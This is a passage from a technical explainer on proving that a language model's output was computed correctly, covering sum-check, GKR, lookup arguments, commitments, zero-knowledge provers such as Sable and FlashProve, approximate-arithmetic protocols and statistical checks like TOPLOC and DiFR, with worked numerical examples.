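Longer lists need more variables. A list of $2^n$ values gets $n$ variables, one for each binary digit of a position, and the straight line becomes the multilinear extension

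$$\tilde f(r) = \sum_{x \in \{0,1\}^n} f(x) \prod_{j=1}^{n} \big(r_j x_j + (1 - r_j)(1 - x_j)\big)$$

This is the only polynomial that matches the list and has degree at most 1 in each variable. Its value at a random point $r$ is a random weighted sum of the whole list, as in Freivalds' check. In the example, the activation line at 7 is −6·5 + 7·1 = −23. Sum-check replaces one variable with a random number in each round, so a layer with 4,096 inputs takes 12 rounds. For a polynomial of degree $d$ in each of $n$ variables, the soundness error is at most $nd/p$.

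### From the output back to the input

To finish the round, the verifier needs the value of the activation line at 7, but it doesn't know the activations. Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum solved this problem in 2008 with a protocol now known by their initials, GKR. The prover states the value, 78, and proves it with another sum-check one layer down. *SafetyNets* (Ghodsi, Gu and Garg, 2017) adapted the protocol to neural networks, whose layers suit it well.

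In the example, the new claim is that −6 times the first activation plus 7 times the second equals −23. Both hidden sums are positive, so ReLU can wait. Each activation is then a weighted sum of the inputs, and combining the two rows of weights in the same way gives −6·(1, 2) + 7·(3, −1) = (15, −19). The claim becomes

$$15 \cdot 1 + (-19) \cdot 2 = -23$$

This is again a sum of two products. The lines are $15 - 34Y$ for the combined weights and $1 + Y$ for the inputs, and the prover sends their product, $15 - 19Y - 34Y^2$. Its values at 0 and 1 are 15 and −38, which add up to −23 as required. If the verifier picks $Y = 4$, then modulo 101 the polynomial equals 1, and the lines equal 81 and 5, whose product is also 1.

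The verifier knows the input, so it can compute the 5 itself. It then has to check only that the output weights give 82 at the point 7 and that the hidden weights give 81 at the point (7, 4). In SafetyNets, the verifier has the weights and computes these values directly. If the weights are secret, the prover has to open its commitment to them at these points.

A prover that lies about the output has to lie about earlier layers too. The prover who claimed 10 and received the challenge 7 now needs an activation value that gives 99 when multiplied by 82, so it has to claim that the hidden layer's value is 32 instead of the correct 78. To support that claim, it has to send another false polynomial, which leads to a false claim about the input, which the verifier knows. The prover escapes detection only if one of the two challenges happens to hide the error, which has a probability of at most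 4/101.

This protocol has no weak spot like the one in the path test, where a prover can hide an error in a single neuron. Every claim along the way depends on all the values in a layer. Ghodsi and colleagues give the soundness error for a whole network as

$$\frac{3b \sum_i n_i}{p}$$

where $b$ is the number of inputs in a batch and $n_i$ is the width of layer $i$. With $p = 2^{61} - 1$, it stays below $2^{-30}$ for the sizes they considered.

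In a transformer, there are more claims to track. The attention step multiplies activations by other activations, so one sum-check leaves two claims about the trace. Many values are also used in several later steps, which leaves several claims about the same list. The prover can merge these claims into one using random weights.

### ReLU by lookup

Sum-check needs low-degree polynomials, and ReLU isn't one. SafetyNets therefore replaces ReLU with squaring in every layer except the last, whose activation function the verifier computes itself. Squaring would change the example's hidden activations to 25 and 1 and its output to 49, so this method works only for networks trained with squaring.

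With a lookup argument, the network can keep ReLU. The prover and verifier agree on a table that lists each possible hidden sum next to its ReLU, with rows such as (−2, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 0) and (1, 1). The prover then shows that every pair of hidden sum and activation in the trace is a row of this table. In the example, the pairs are (5, 5) and (1, 1). In the false trace, the second pair is (1, 2), which isn't in the table.

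The verifier doesn't inspect the pairs one by one. After the prover has committed to them, the verifier draws a random number $\beta$ that turns each pair $(z, a)$ into the single number $z + \beta a$. With $\beta = 10$, the honest pairs become 55 and 11. LogUp, a method that Haböck published in 2022, then compares two sums of fractions:

$$\sum_i \frac{1}{Z - t_i} = \sum_{v} \frac{m(v)}{Z - v}$$

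The left side has one fraction for each pair $t_i$ in the trace, and the right side has one for each table row $v$, multiplied by $m(v)$, the number of times the trace uses that row. The prover must also commit to these counts before the verifier draws $Z$. If every pair is in the table, the two sides are the same formula. A pair outside the table adds a fraction on the left that nothing on the right can cancel, so the sides agree only for a few values of $Z$.

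If $Z = 30$, the honest pairs give 1/(30 − 55) + 1/(30 − 11) = 4 + 16 = 20 modulo 101 on both sides. The false pair (1, 2) becomes 21, which changes the left side to 4 + 1/(30 − 21) = 4 + 45 = 49. To make the right side equal 49 as well, the prover would have had to choose suitable counts before knowing $\beta$ or $Z$.

To check such a sum, the prover adds the fractions in pairs, then adds the results in pairs, and so on, and proves this tree of additions with GKR. The check can miss an error if the number of lookups reaches the prime. For example, repeating the false pair 101 times gives 101/(Z − 21), which is zero modulo 101, so the error disappears. Solberg ran into this limit with Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters. A text of 16,384 tokens needs about 700 billion lookups, far more than the prime of two billion. Sable therefore splits the lookups into groups of at most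 2³⁰ and keeps separate counts for each group.

Hidden sums in a real model can take far more values than a table can list, so the prover has to round them to a smaller range or cut them into pieces. Sable uses one table with 2²⁶ rows for everything, including the limits on remainders. *NanoZK* (Wang, 2026) uses a table with 65,536 rows for each function.

### Softmax by lookup

Softmax turns a list of scores into positive shares that add up to 1. Each share is proportional to $e^s$, where $s$ is the score. In a transformer, these shares determine how much each earlier position contributes to the current one. Sable proves this calculation in four steps, shown here for the scores 3 and 1:

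1. The prover states the largest score, 3, and its position.
2. For each score, it subtracts the score from the maximum and looks up the difference in a table of $1024 \cdot e^{-x}$, rounded to whole numbers. The differences 0 and 2 give 1,024 and 139.
3. It adds these up to get 1,163.
4. It divides by the total with the help of a table of reciprocals. The shares are about 88% and 12%.

A false maximum also fails the proof's checks. If the prover states 1, the difference for the score 3 is −2, and the table has no negative entries. If the prover states 4, both differences are in the table, but no position has a score of 4. For the division, NanoZK instead has the prover supply the quotient, and the proof checks it by multiplying it by the divisor.

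### Opening a commitment at a random point

The proof now depends on claims such as "the committed output weights give 82 at the point 7". To prove such a claim, the prover needs a polynomial commitment, which it can open at any point. A Merkle tree over the weights themselves can open only the stored values, 2 and −1.

Sable builds one from a Merkle tree and an error-correcting code. In the example, the prover treats the output weights as the coefficients of $f(X) = 2 - X$ and evaluates it at 1, −1, 10 and −10. It gets 1, 3, −8 and 12, and commits to these four numbers instead of the two weights. The verifier picks one of the pairs $\omega, -\omega$, and the prover opens the two values $a$ and $b$ there. The verifier then computes

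$$(1 - r)\,\frac{a + b}{2} + r\,\frac{a - b}{2\omega}$$

For $r = 7$ and the pair 1 and 3, this is −6·2 + 7·(−1) = −19, or 82 modulo 101. The other pair, −8 and 12 with $\omega = 10$, gives the same result. A prover who claims 83 fails the check at both pairs.

The prover applies the formula repeatedly to a long list, halving the number of values each time, until one number is left. BaseFold, the method Sable uses, draws new random numbers for this folding and connects the result to the claimed point with another sum-check.

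A dishonest prover can commit to numbers that don't come from any polynomial of the right degree. For example, it can change the first pair to give 83 and leave the second alone. Checking one random pair then misses the fraud half the time, so the verifier needs many random checks. Sable opens each column of numbers at 153 random places, which reduces the probability of missing a fraud to about $2^{-73}$.

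Systems that use other kinds of commitment follow the same plan. For example, zkLLM, a 2024 prover for language models, replaces the hash tree with a commitment based on elliptic curves, which makes the openings very short.

### Soundness, short proofs and zero knowledge

These proofs are usually called zkSNARKs, short for "zero-knowledge succinct non-interactive arguments of knowledge". A system can have some of these properties without the others. "Succinct" means that the proof is short and quick to check. "Argument" means that soundness holds only against provers who can't break the cryptography, and "of knowledge" means that the prover must hold weights and a trace that fit the claim.

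SafetyNets is sound, and its messages are short, but it isn't zero-knowledge. In the example, the prover's polynomial $10 - 23X + 12X^2$ has the value 10 at 0, which is the first output weight times the first activation. A verifier who knows that the weight is 2 learns that the activation is 5. The value at 1 is −1, which reveals the other activation in the same way. Ghodsi and colleagues designed SafetyNets to guarantee correct results and state that it provides no privacy.

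Sable is also sound, and Solberg puts its error at $2^{-103}$. This figure includes a proof of work, a puzzle that the prover must solve before it learns which places to open. The puzzle takes about $2^{30}$ attempts, so offline retries require that much more computation. Sable's proofs are neither short nor zero-knowledge.

FlashProve, a prototype that Anthropic published in November 2026, is both sound and zero-knowledge, but its proofs are much longer than zkLLM's. The table compares the four systems.

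| System | Size of a proof | Hides weights and activations from the verifier |
|---|---|---|
| SafetyNets | under 8 kB exchanged, for small networks | no |
| zkLLM | 183 kB, for Llama-2-7B | yes |
| FlashProve | 18.8 MB, for Llama 4 Maverick | yes |
| Sable | 106 to 477 MiB, for three Qwen models | no |

Anchuri and colleagues measured zkLLM's proof to compare it with their own path test, which needs about 1.7 MB to check one path through the same model. The zero-knowledge proof covers the whole run but is about nine times smaller, because it contains no lists of activations.

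Recursion can turn a long proof into a short one. Checking a proof is a computation, so the prover can produce a second proof that the check succeeded and send only that. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) uses recursion to get constant-size proofs for a version of DeepSeek's language model. Solberg plans to do the same for Sable but has built only some of the parts. Checking a Sable proof for 4,096 tokens takes 4.2 million hash operations, and the second proof would have to cover all of them.

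### How the weights would leak from Sable

Opening the commitment in the example revealed the values 1 and 3. Half their sum is 2 and half their difference is −1, so the verifier learned both output weights from a single check. For a larger list, each opened value gives one linear equation in the weights, and with enough equations the verifier can solve for all of them.

Solberg works out how long this takes for Sable. A column of 2²³ weights becomes 2²⁴ committed numbers, and any half of these determine the column. The numbers sit in 2²² groups of four, and each proof opens 153 groups at random. Later proofs often open groups that an observer has already seen, so after $T$ proofs the observer has an expected share of

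$$1 - e^{-153\,T / 2^{22}}$$

This reaches one half at $T = 2^{22} \ln 2 / 153$, or about 19,000 proofs. A popular service answers that many requests quickly, so a company that used Sable as it stands for a secret model would soon reveal the model. Solberg therefore recommends Sable only for models whose weights are already public.

### What masking adds

To prevent this, the prover has to hide the opened parts of the commitment, the polynomials it sends during sum-check, and the values it states at the end of each sum-check.

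The prover adds random coefficients to the polynomial before committing to it. Instead of $2 - X$, it commits to $2 - X + sX^2 + tX^3$ with random $s$ and $t$, and to a correspondingly longer list of values. With $s = 30$ and $t = 8$, the values at 1 and −1 are 39 and 25 instead of 1 and 3. Every pair of values is equally likely, whatever the weights are. The prover also hashes each entry with a random string to hide the entries it doesn't open.

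However, two random coefficients protect only two openings, and the commitment to the weights has to last for many proofs. FlashProve has such a limit, which Solberg puts at 688,127 batches per commitment. After that, the provider has to commit to the weights again. His account of its tests mentions batches of 24 requests, which would make the limit about 16.5 million requests. This agrees with the figure of roughly 16 million in Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026). In the preprint *FlashProve-Next*, Song (2026), an independent researcher, proposes to remove the limit by checking the openings inside the zero-knowledge proof, where the verifier never sees them.

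In sum-check, the prover hides its polynomial $g$ by adding a random one. Before the round starts, it commits to $m(X) = 40 + 13X + 77X^2$ and states that $m(0) + m(1)$ is 69 modulo 101. The verifier replies with a random nonzero number, say 3, and the two run the round on $g + 3m$, which is $29 + 16X + 41X^2$. Its values at 0 and 1 sum to 14, matching 9 + 3·69. Its value at 7 is 29. The prover opens $m(7) = 66$, and the verifier subtracts 3·66 to get 33, as before. Since $m$ is random, the polynomial the verifier sees is random too, apart from its sum. Soundness requires the random factor, because without it a prover who claimed 10 instead of 9 could cancel the error by stating 68 instead of 69.

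The activation line's value at 7, which is 78, still reveals something about the two activations because it is a combination of them. To hide them, the prover can add a random multiple of $X(1 - X)$ to the line. This term is zero at 0 and 1, so it doesn't change the activations, but it makes the value at any other point random. With the multiple 20, the prover states 46 instead of 78. The added term raises the degree of the polynomials in the round, which slightly increases the soundness error.

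Solberg calls each of these techniques standard but says that combining them with Sable's prover, which handles a model piece by piece, needs its own analysis. The extra computation may be small. The company Succinct claims in *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* (Dalal) that its tool VEIL adds zero knowledge to hash-based proofs of this type for about 3% more computation. The claim rests on thirty pages of new arguments that have not been peer reviewed, though the company used a language model to check the main theorems in Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs.

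### From zkCNN to DeepProve

zkCNN (2021) applied sum-check and GKR to image-recognition networks, with a special protocol for convolutions, the sliding weighted sums that such networks use. zkLLM added the lookups that language models need and a dedicated protocol for attention, and it handled models with up to 13 billion parameters. Qu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *zkGPT*, reduced the work for non-linear steps by merging their equations and rearranged the computation so that more of it could run in parallel.

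These systems did not settle how to prove a whole reply. *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) describes zkGPT as a partial implementation for a single token and zkLLM as covering only parts of the computation, such as softmax. The description of zkLLM seems to conflict with Anchuri and colleagues' report of running it on the entire inference process of Llama-2-7B.

A system of equations that reproduced the generation of a reply token by token would become very large. DeepProve instead certifies the finished sequence. Sable does this with a single pass over the prompt and reply together, the same shortcut that speeds up recomputation. The prover proves that this pass was computed correctly, then proves that the model's rule for choosing tokens produces each token in the reply. If the rule is to choose the token with the highest score, the prover shows that no other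 score is larger. Gailly and colleagues combine sum-check and lookups to cover all the operations in GPT-2 and Gemma 3.

### NanoZK's chain of layer proofs

NanoZK divides the proof by layer instead of passing claims backwards through the network. As in Lim and Yong's system, neighbouring parts share a commitment to the activations between them, but the verifier checks every layer's proof instead of a sample. For the example network, one proof would show that the input leads to the committed hidden activations, and another would show that these lead to 9.

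If the final output is false, the prover has either proved a false statement at some layer or opened one commitment to two different values. The total soundness error is therefore at most the sum of the layers' errors, plus small terms for the commitments. Wang calculates about $3 \times 10^{-37}$ for 32 layers.

The layers can be proved in parallel, and the 24 partial proofs for a 12-layer model add up to about 83 kB. Wang's figures for a model the size of GPT-2 are partly projections, because the largest complete transformer block tested was one sixth as wide. The privacy argument also assumes that the verifier can't guess the activations, which holds only if the prompts are hard to guess.

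### FlashProve

Anthropic built FlashProve with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare, and tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, a mixture-of-experts model that uses only part of its 400 billion parameters for each token. Solberg describes the design as broadly similar to Sable's. FlashProve replaces the model with an integer version, uses tables for the non-linear steps and commits to the data with error-correcting codes and Merkle trees. Unlike Sable, it masks all of this. Anthropic's team also proved completeness, soundness and zero knowledge in Lean. Those proofs cover the protocol on paper but not the fast C++ programs, for which the team relied on tests.

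Help Net Security says FlashProve proves that a specific model generated a specific reply. Solberg, whose system competes with FlashProve, describes a narrower proof. By default, it covers only one token, the one with the highest score after a given text. A customer who receives a 200-token reply with a proof for its last token learns little about how the other 199 were generated. An optional setting checks every token, but by a looser criterion than the highest score. FlashProve also doesn't check random sampling or detect when the provider cuts a reply short. Sable detects shortened replies because its claim includes the rule for when the model stops.

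According to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026), Anthropic says FlashProve can only handle texts of up to 1,024 tokens and works only for mixture-of-experts models.

### What the verifier still sees

A zero-knowledge proof still discloses the claim being proved, which normally includes the output, the rule for choosing tokens and the commitment to the weights. A customer also sees the prompt. NanoZK can hide the prompt from an auditor by providing only a commitment to it. The provider still sees the prompt, which it needs to run the model.

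Some providers put a secret instruction in front of each customer's prompt. In Sable, the customer has to see the full text the model processed, including any such instruction, because a proof about a longer text proves a different claim. To keep these instructions secret, Song includes them in the commitment. Even then, the verifier may see everything the provider's interface already reports, such as the number of tokens in the model's hidden reasoning.

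The architecture usually stays visible as well, because the verifier has to know which equations to check, and these depend on the number of layers, their widths and the connections between them. In the example, the verifier can tell from the two one-round sum-checks that the network has two layers with two inputs each. Infobae confirms that FlashProve hides the weights but not the architecture.

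Guo, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Architecture-private Zero-knowledge Proof of Neural Networks*, showed how to hide the architecture of image-recognition networks. Earlier proofs for such networks disclosed the number and order of layers, the size of each convolution and the connections that skip layers. In the new scheme, the prover commits to the architecture along with the weights. The equations contain the committed architecture choices as unknowns, and an additional proof shows that these choices describe a valid network. For 64 runs of VGG16, the scheme took 30% longer than the best one that reveals the architecture. The work focused on convolutional networks, so it doesn't directly cover transformers. Song's design aims to conceal a language model's depth, width and type, but so far leaves its approximate size visible.

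The prover's behaviour can leak information that the proof hides. Infobae reports that Anthropic warns that the time FlashProve takes to produce a proof might reveal something about the weights. The current version does not address this problem, according to Infobae.

A missing proof can be just as informative. Suppose the tables for the example network cover hidden activations only up to 7, so the prover must refuse if one is larger. On the input (2, 0), the hidden activations are 2 and 6, and the proof succeeds. On (3, 0), they are 3 and 9, and the prover refuses. From these two outcomes, the verifier can conclude that the largest weight on the first input is more than 7/3 and at most 7/2, so it must be 3 if the weights are whole numbers.

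Song argues that if such refusals happen at any rate above zero, an observer can eventually distinguish two secret models. Song's own target is at most one failure in about a million replies, even for prompts designed to cause one. In Sable, the prover must also stop if an intermediate value leaves its permitted range. Solberg found no such case in about 3.5 million tokens of ordinary text or in 160 sequences meant to provoke one, but an attacker who knows the weights could search more systematically.

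## What can be proven when the arithmetic is rounded?

A zero-knowledge proof needs a network in which every step has one right answer. Language models normally run in floating point, which keeps only a fixed number of leading digits of each number, and there the answer depends on the order of the additions. A 32-bit floating-point number has 24 binary digits of precision. Near 100,000,000, neighbouring values are 8 apart, so adding 1 changes nothing:

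$$(100{,}000{,}000 + 1) - 100{,}000{,}000 = 0$$

Subtracting first gives a different result:

$$(100{,}000{,}000 - 100{,}000{,}000) + 1 = 1$$

### Why honest runs differ

A neuron in a large model adds up thousands of products. A graphics processor splits this sum into pieces, computes them in parallel and adds the partial sums. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) explains that the order of the additions depends on the type of processor, the kernel (the small program that carries out an operation) and how many requests the server is handling. In a mixture-of-experts model, other customers' requests can also affect which parts of the network process a token.

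Tiny rounding differences can change much of a reply. If two candidate tokens have almost the same score, a rounding difference can decide which one the model chooses, and every later token then builds on different text. Karvonen and colleagues cite a test by Thinking Machines Lab, which ran the same prompt 1,000 times on a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model. The model always chose the token with the highest score, yet it produced 80 different replies.

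A verifier must therefore tolerate small differences to avoid rejecting honest provers, but a dishonest prover can exploit that tolerance. Suppose the example network's verifier accepts any activation within 0.1 of the value it recomputes. The prover can claim 5.1 and 0.9 for the hidden activations instead of 5 and 1. The output equation then gives 2·5.1 − 0.9 = 9.3, and the prover can add another 0.1 and claim 9.4. Every local check passes, but the output is wrong by four times the tolerance. A dishonest prover can make every error shift the output in the same direction, whereas honest rounding errors partly cancel.

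Fixing the order of the additions removes the problem for a verifier who can rerun the model. Thinking Machines Lab wrote kernels whose results don't depend on the number of requests, as long as the hardware and software stay the same. Verde's library provides similar consistency across different processors but slows the model down. Karvonen and colleagues expect statistical checks to remain necessary because providers use many combinations of hardware and software.

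### Proving an integer model instead

Sable and similar provers avoid order-dependent rounding by using an integer model, because whole-number addition gives the same total in any order. The proof then covers only the integer model, so someone has to measure how much that model differs from the original.

Solberg compared Sable's integer version of Qwen2.5-32B with the 16-bit original on WikiText-2, a standard collection of Wikipedia text. The two models' top choices for the next token matched at 86.3% of positions. The integer model gave the actual next token about 7.7% less probability on average (a geometric mean), so its perplexity, which is the inverse of that average, was 8.3% higher. Solberg traces about a third of the gap to the attention step, where Sable rounds two sets of numbers, the queries and keys, to 8 bits.

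With differences this large, the provider has to serve the integer model. If it answered with the floating-point model and then tried to prove the reply with Sable, the proof would fail at the first token where the two models disagreed. At 86.3% agreement per token, and treating tokens as independent, only about 5% of 20-token replies would be identical. The real share may be higher, because Wikipedia text is probably harder to predict than a model's own replies, but a provider couldn't rely on the replies matching.

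Lim and Yong's integer version of TinyLlama produced nonsense at first because the conversion software stored each activation in the residual stream in only 12 bits. The residual stream is the running list of activations to which each layer adds its results. Twelve bits allow 4,096 values. If activations range from −1,000 to 1,000, these values are about 0.5 apart, and any activation within about 0.24 of zero becomes zero. Lim and Yong widened the residual stream to about 24 bits, which puts the values about 0.0001 apart over the same range. They then measured agreement with a 32-bit floating-point run over 334,705 positions of WikiText-2.

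| System | Model | Compared with | Same top token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | 16-bit model | 86.3% |
| Sampled Layerwise Proofs | TinyLlama | 32-bit model | 84.8% to 84.9% |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick | 16-bit model | 93.2% and 90.6% |

The two FlashProve figures come from different sets of WikiText-2 text. According to Solberg, FlashProve's top token differed from the 16-bit model's at 6.8% of positions in one set and 9.4% in the other.

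The table doesn't show which system has the best integer arithmetic, because the underlying models differ. If a model often gives its top two words nearly equal probabilities, the same rounding error will change its top choice more often. The references differ too, and FlashProve starts from a version of Llama 4 Maverick whose weights a third party had already reduced to 4 bits.

Agreement on the top token is also a weak measure of quality, since swapping one good word for another counts as a mismatch. Solberg therefore tested two newer models, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, on complete tasks. Their integer versions scored within 1.6 percentage points of the 16-bit originals on MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions) and within 1.7 points on GSM8K (school mathematics problems). For these models, Solberg also adjusted how Sable scales queries and keys, which removed 23% of the perplexity gap for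 Qwen3-32B and 53% for Qwen3-30B-A3B. The task results therefore don't show how much quality Qwen2.5-32B loses at 86.3% agreement. He reports that FlashProve's developers ran no task benchmark.

Even a proof about an integer model can allow some error. Lim and Yong's proofs check normalisation, which rescales a list of activations, only to within an error bound, so several results can pass. Lim and Yong haven't proved that all of these results lead to the same tokens. Solberg, in contrast, proves that each step in Sable has exactly one acceptable result.

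### Approximate sum-check

A proof can also show that the claimed output is close to the exact result of the original real-number computation. *Sum-check protocol for approximate computations* (Bitan, DeStefano and colleagues, 2025) adapts sum-check for this purpose. Its verifier works with real or complex numbers instead of a finite field, and treats two values as equal if they differ by at most a tolerance $\delta$, which it tightens from round to round. The protocol should reject any claim whose error exceeds a larger number, $\Delta$.

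The gap between the two has to be very large, because a prover can shrink its error without ever eliminating it. The example network's output is 9 = $g(0) + g(1)$, where $g(X) = 10 - 23X + 12X^2$. Suppose a prover claims 10, an error of 1, and sends a false polynomial that differs from $g$ by

$$e(X) = 2\big(X - \tfrac12\big)^2$$

This difference is 1/2 at both 0 and 1, so the false polynomial's values there add up to 10, as the verifier requires. The verifier then picks a random number $r$ between 0 and 1, and the prover's error becomes $e(r)$. An exact check would miss the error only at $r = 1/2$. A check with a tolerance of 0.01 misses it whenever $r$ is within about 0.07 of 1/2, which happens 14% of the time.

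Even with a less lucky challenge, the error at least halves, because $e(r)$ is never more than 1/2. If $r = 0.3$, it falls to 0.08. In the next round, the prover can use a scaled-down version of the same difference, and if that challenge is 0.8, the error falls to 0.0144. In a finite field, by contrast, a nearly correct claim is no better for the prover than any other false one.

This attack typically shrinks the error about 15-fold per round, while the protocol only halves the tolerance. A layer with 4,096 inputs needs 12 rounds, after which the error has typically shrunk about 26 billion times more than the tolerance has.

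Bitan and colleagues prove a limit on all such strategies. For $v$ rounds with polynomials of degree $d$ and a set $S$ of possible challenges, the soundness error is at most

$$\frac{vd}{|S|} + 2^v \left(\frac{(v+1)\,\delta}{\Delta}\right)^{1/c_d}$$

The first term comes from ordinary sum-check and becomes negligible when there are enough possible challenges. The second term covers the gradual attack. The constant $c_d$ is about $3d$ for real numbers and about $2d$ for complex numbers, where the challenges are evenly spaced points on the circle of radius 1 around zero. For 12 rounds of degree 2 and a soundness error of 1%, the formula requires $\delta$ to be about $10^{34}$ times smaller than $\Delta$ with real numbers and about $10^{23}$ times smaller with complex ones. 64-bit floating point has only about 16 decimal digits of precision, so the parties would need higher-precision arithmetic.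 Bitan and colleagues note that numerical optimisation gives a somewhat better bound.

The Fiat-Shamir transform makes the attack easier because the prover can retry one round at a time and keep its progress. With 100 attempts per round, the prover would typically find a challenge within about 0.005 of 1/2, which shrinks the error about 20,000-fold. Bitan and colleagues construct such a round-by-round strategy that comes close to the limit they prove.

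### From one sum to a whole circuit

Bitan and colleagues left complete circuits to later work. *Delegating Computation with Approximate Arithmetic* (Das, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) adapted the GKR protocol to layered circuits of additions and multiplications in approximate arithmetic.

Their guarantee has two thresholds, $\Delta_0 < \Delta$. The verifier always accepts an honest prover whose claimed output is within $\Delta_0$ of the exact one. If the claim is off by more than $\Delta$, the verifier rejects it with high probability, whatever the prover does. Between the thresholds, it may do either. With $\Delta_0 = 0.001$ and $\Delta = 0.5$, the verifier of the example network would accept 9.0005 from an honest prover, almost always reject 8, and could accept or reject 9.2. Two thresholds are needed because both parties round, so a claim just inside a single limit could appear to be just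 outside it.

Das and colleagues set the intermediate thresholds in reverse order, starting from the final check against the known input. The verifier's rounding determines the smallest error it can detect in that check. Each earlier threshold must be large enough that an error above it will almost certainly still exceed the next threshold after another random challenge.

For example, the difference $e(X)$ shrinks an error more than 20,000-fold with a probability of only 1%. If the final check detects errors above $10^{-12}$, the threshold can therefore be $2 \cdot 10^{-8}$ one round earlier and $4 \cdot 10^{-4}$ the round before that. If a prover uses this attack and has an error above $4 \cdot 10^{-4}$ two rounds before the end, the final check catches it with probability at least 98%. The error can still shrink in both rounds, but probably not by enough to escape detection.

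Each added round increases the ratio between the first threshold and the last, so a deep network needs a very precise final check. The number of digits needed in Das and colleagues' proof grows roughly in proportion to the network's depth.

Das and colleagues also had to change how GKR combines claims. A multiplication leaves the verifier with two claims about the next layer, at two different points. The usual method replaces them with one claim at a random point on the line through both, but that point may lie off the unit circle, where the error bounds no longer hold. Das and colleagues instead add the two claims using a random weight from the circle, which leaves both points unchanged.

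Both papers are theoretical, and neither reports an implementation for a large model. Das and colleagues' theorem covers only circuits made of additions and multiplications, so a transformer's ReLU or softmax steps would need a polynomial approximation or a separate method. Das and colleagues also describe a zero-knowledge version that can hide part of the input.

In *Spain*, DeStefano, Golub and colleagues built a related system and tested it on programs including fluid simulations and GPT-2. The system doesn't aim to hide the computation. It limits the error of each operation instead of the final output. To check that 1 divided by 3 is 0.333, it requires only that 3·0.333 be within a small tolerance of 1, here 0.001. Ordinary proofs work in a finite field, where there is no measure of how close two numbers are, so they have to represent the binary digits explicitly, which takes many more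 equations. In Spain, the prover commits to its values as fractions before the verifier picks a random prime, and then proves in that prime's field that every equation holds approximately. Users must work out how far the permitted errors can add up, as they did in the example network's output of 9.4.

### TOPLOC

A verifier who has the weights can use much less computation by rerunning the model and testing whether the differences look like ordinary rounding. Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025) do this in *TOPLOC* with a short fingerprint of the activations. They found that small activations are much less stable than large ones, because a small activation often results from two large numbers that nearly cancel, and a rounding difference can turn it into an exact zero.

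Once every 32 tokens, the provider takes the 128 largest activations from the last hidden state and encodes their positions and values in a polynomial. Suppose it used only two, 7 at position 2 and 13 at position 5. The line $3 + 2X$ passes through both, so the provider sends the numbers 3 and 2. The verifier processes the prompt and finished reply in a single pass and finds its own largest activations. If they are also at positions 2 and 5, it evaluates the line there, gets 7 and 13, and compares these with its own values. The provider doesn't have to send the positions because the verifier finds them itself.

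With 128 activations, the polynomial has 128 coefficients of two bytes each. For Llama-3.1-8B, Ong and colleagues' whole fingerprint takes 258 bytes per 32 tokens, compared with 262 kB for the complete hidden states.

The verifier allows for rounding by comparing each floating-point number's exponent, which gives its rough size, separately from its mantissa, which gives its digits. It rejects the run if too many exponents differ or if the mantissas differ too much on average.

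In tests on 2,000 prompts with four models, TOPLOC accepted every run of the right model and rejected every run of a different one. It also detected hidden instructions added to the prompt and 16-bit runs presented as 32-bit. Switching to another graphics processor or attention kernel caused no false alarms. Ong and colleagues chose their thresholds after analysing the errors in these experiments, so a perfect score is weaker evidence than it would be on new data.

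The margin between 16-bit and 8-bit runs was small. Karvonen and colleagues say that TOPLOC's single threshold for all models fails to detect such minor changes. The fingerprint also doesn't show how the provider chose the tokens, so it misses the small-model fraud that VeriLLM's last segment has to check for. A malicious customer might also make an honest provider fail the check by searching for prompts whose rounding errors are large enough to exceed the tolerance.

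### DiFR

Karvonen and colleagues check the choice of tokens directly. Many systems choose a token at random by adding a random number to each candidate's score and taking the highest total. A shared seed lets the verifier reproduce these random numbers, so its choice should differ from the provider's only because of rounding.

Suppose the verifier computes totals of 9.30 for token A, 9.25 for token B and 6.10 for token C. If the provider chose A, the gap from the highest total is 0. Choosing B gives a gap of 0.05, which rounding could explain, but choosing C gives a suspicious gap of 3.20. The method, Token-DiFR, caps very large gaps, averages the results over many tokens and compares that average with averages from trusted runs. It needs only the text of the reply and adds no work for the provider.

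In Karvonen and colleagues' tests, Token-DiFR detected weights reduced to 4 bits with an AUC above 0.999 within 300 tokens. AUC measures how well a test separates two groups, from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect separation. Karvonen and colleagues counted only settings that falsely flag at most 1% of honest batches. Subtler changes took more tokens to detect, typically 1,000 to 5,000 when the provider stored the model's memory of earlier tokens in 8 bits.

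A variant called Activation-DiFR compares activations instead. The provider sends a few random weighted sums of them, and the verifier measures the distance to its own sums. In the example, the weights (7, 20) give a total of 55 for the correct hidden activations. Slightly rounded activations, such as (5.01, 0.99), give 54.87, while the false ones (5, 2) give 75. This method detected 4-bit model weights from two tokens and sent 25% to 75% less data than earlier fingerprints. Like TOPLOC, it can't be used to check how the provider chose the tokens, so Karvonen and colleagues recommend using both variants for critical applications.

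The verifier needs the weights, the prompt, the exact sampling procedure and a set of trusted runs for calibration. Token-DiFR also needs the seed, unless the customer asks for the highest-scoring token every time. Customers can already use such requests to audit providers of open models, but a provider could serve the right model for those requests and a cheaper one for all others. If the weights are secret, only the company or someone it trusts with them can run the test.

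### What fits inside the tolerance

A provider that stays within the range of honest rounding still has some control over the reply. In Karvonen and colleagues' tests, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly, and the rest usually had only two or three candidates. A 300-token reply would then have up to about six places where an honest run might differ. With two candidates at each, a dishonest provider could choose among roughly 64 replies. Most would probably mean the same thing, but if "yes" and "no" are nearly tied, the choice could reverse the answer. The provider could also use these choices to hide a few bits of a secret message.

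A test that averages gaps can miss a large change to a few tokens. Suppose honest batches of 5,000 tokens have an average gap of 0.010, and the verifier caps each gap at 5 and flags averages above 0.012. The gaps in a batch can total 10 more than usual without being flagged, so a provider could replace two tokens with any others. Also checking the largest single gap would reveal this. Karvonen and colleagues recommend running several such tests in parallel, because rules that emphasise rare, large gaps work better for some faults.

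Unlike the approximate proofs, these tests have no proven bound on soundness error that holds for every possible prover, and the evidence for them comes from trials of particular deviations. Karvonen and colleagues tried one deliberate attack, in which the provider adjusted the randomness of a degraded model's choices until its replies looked as probable on average as the undegraded model's. The attack defeated a simpler test based on token probabilities but not Token-DiFR.

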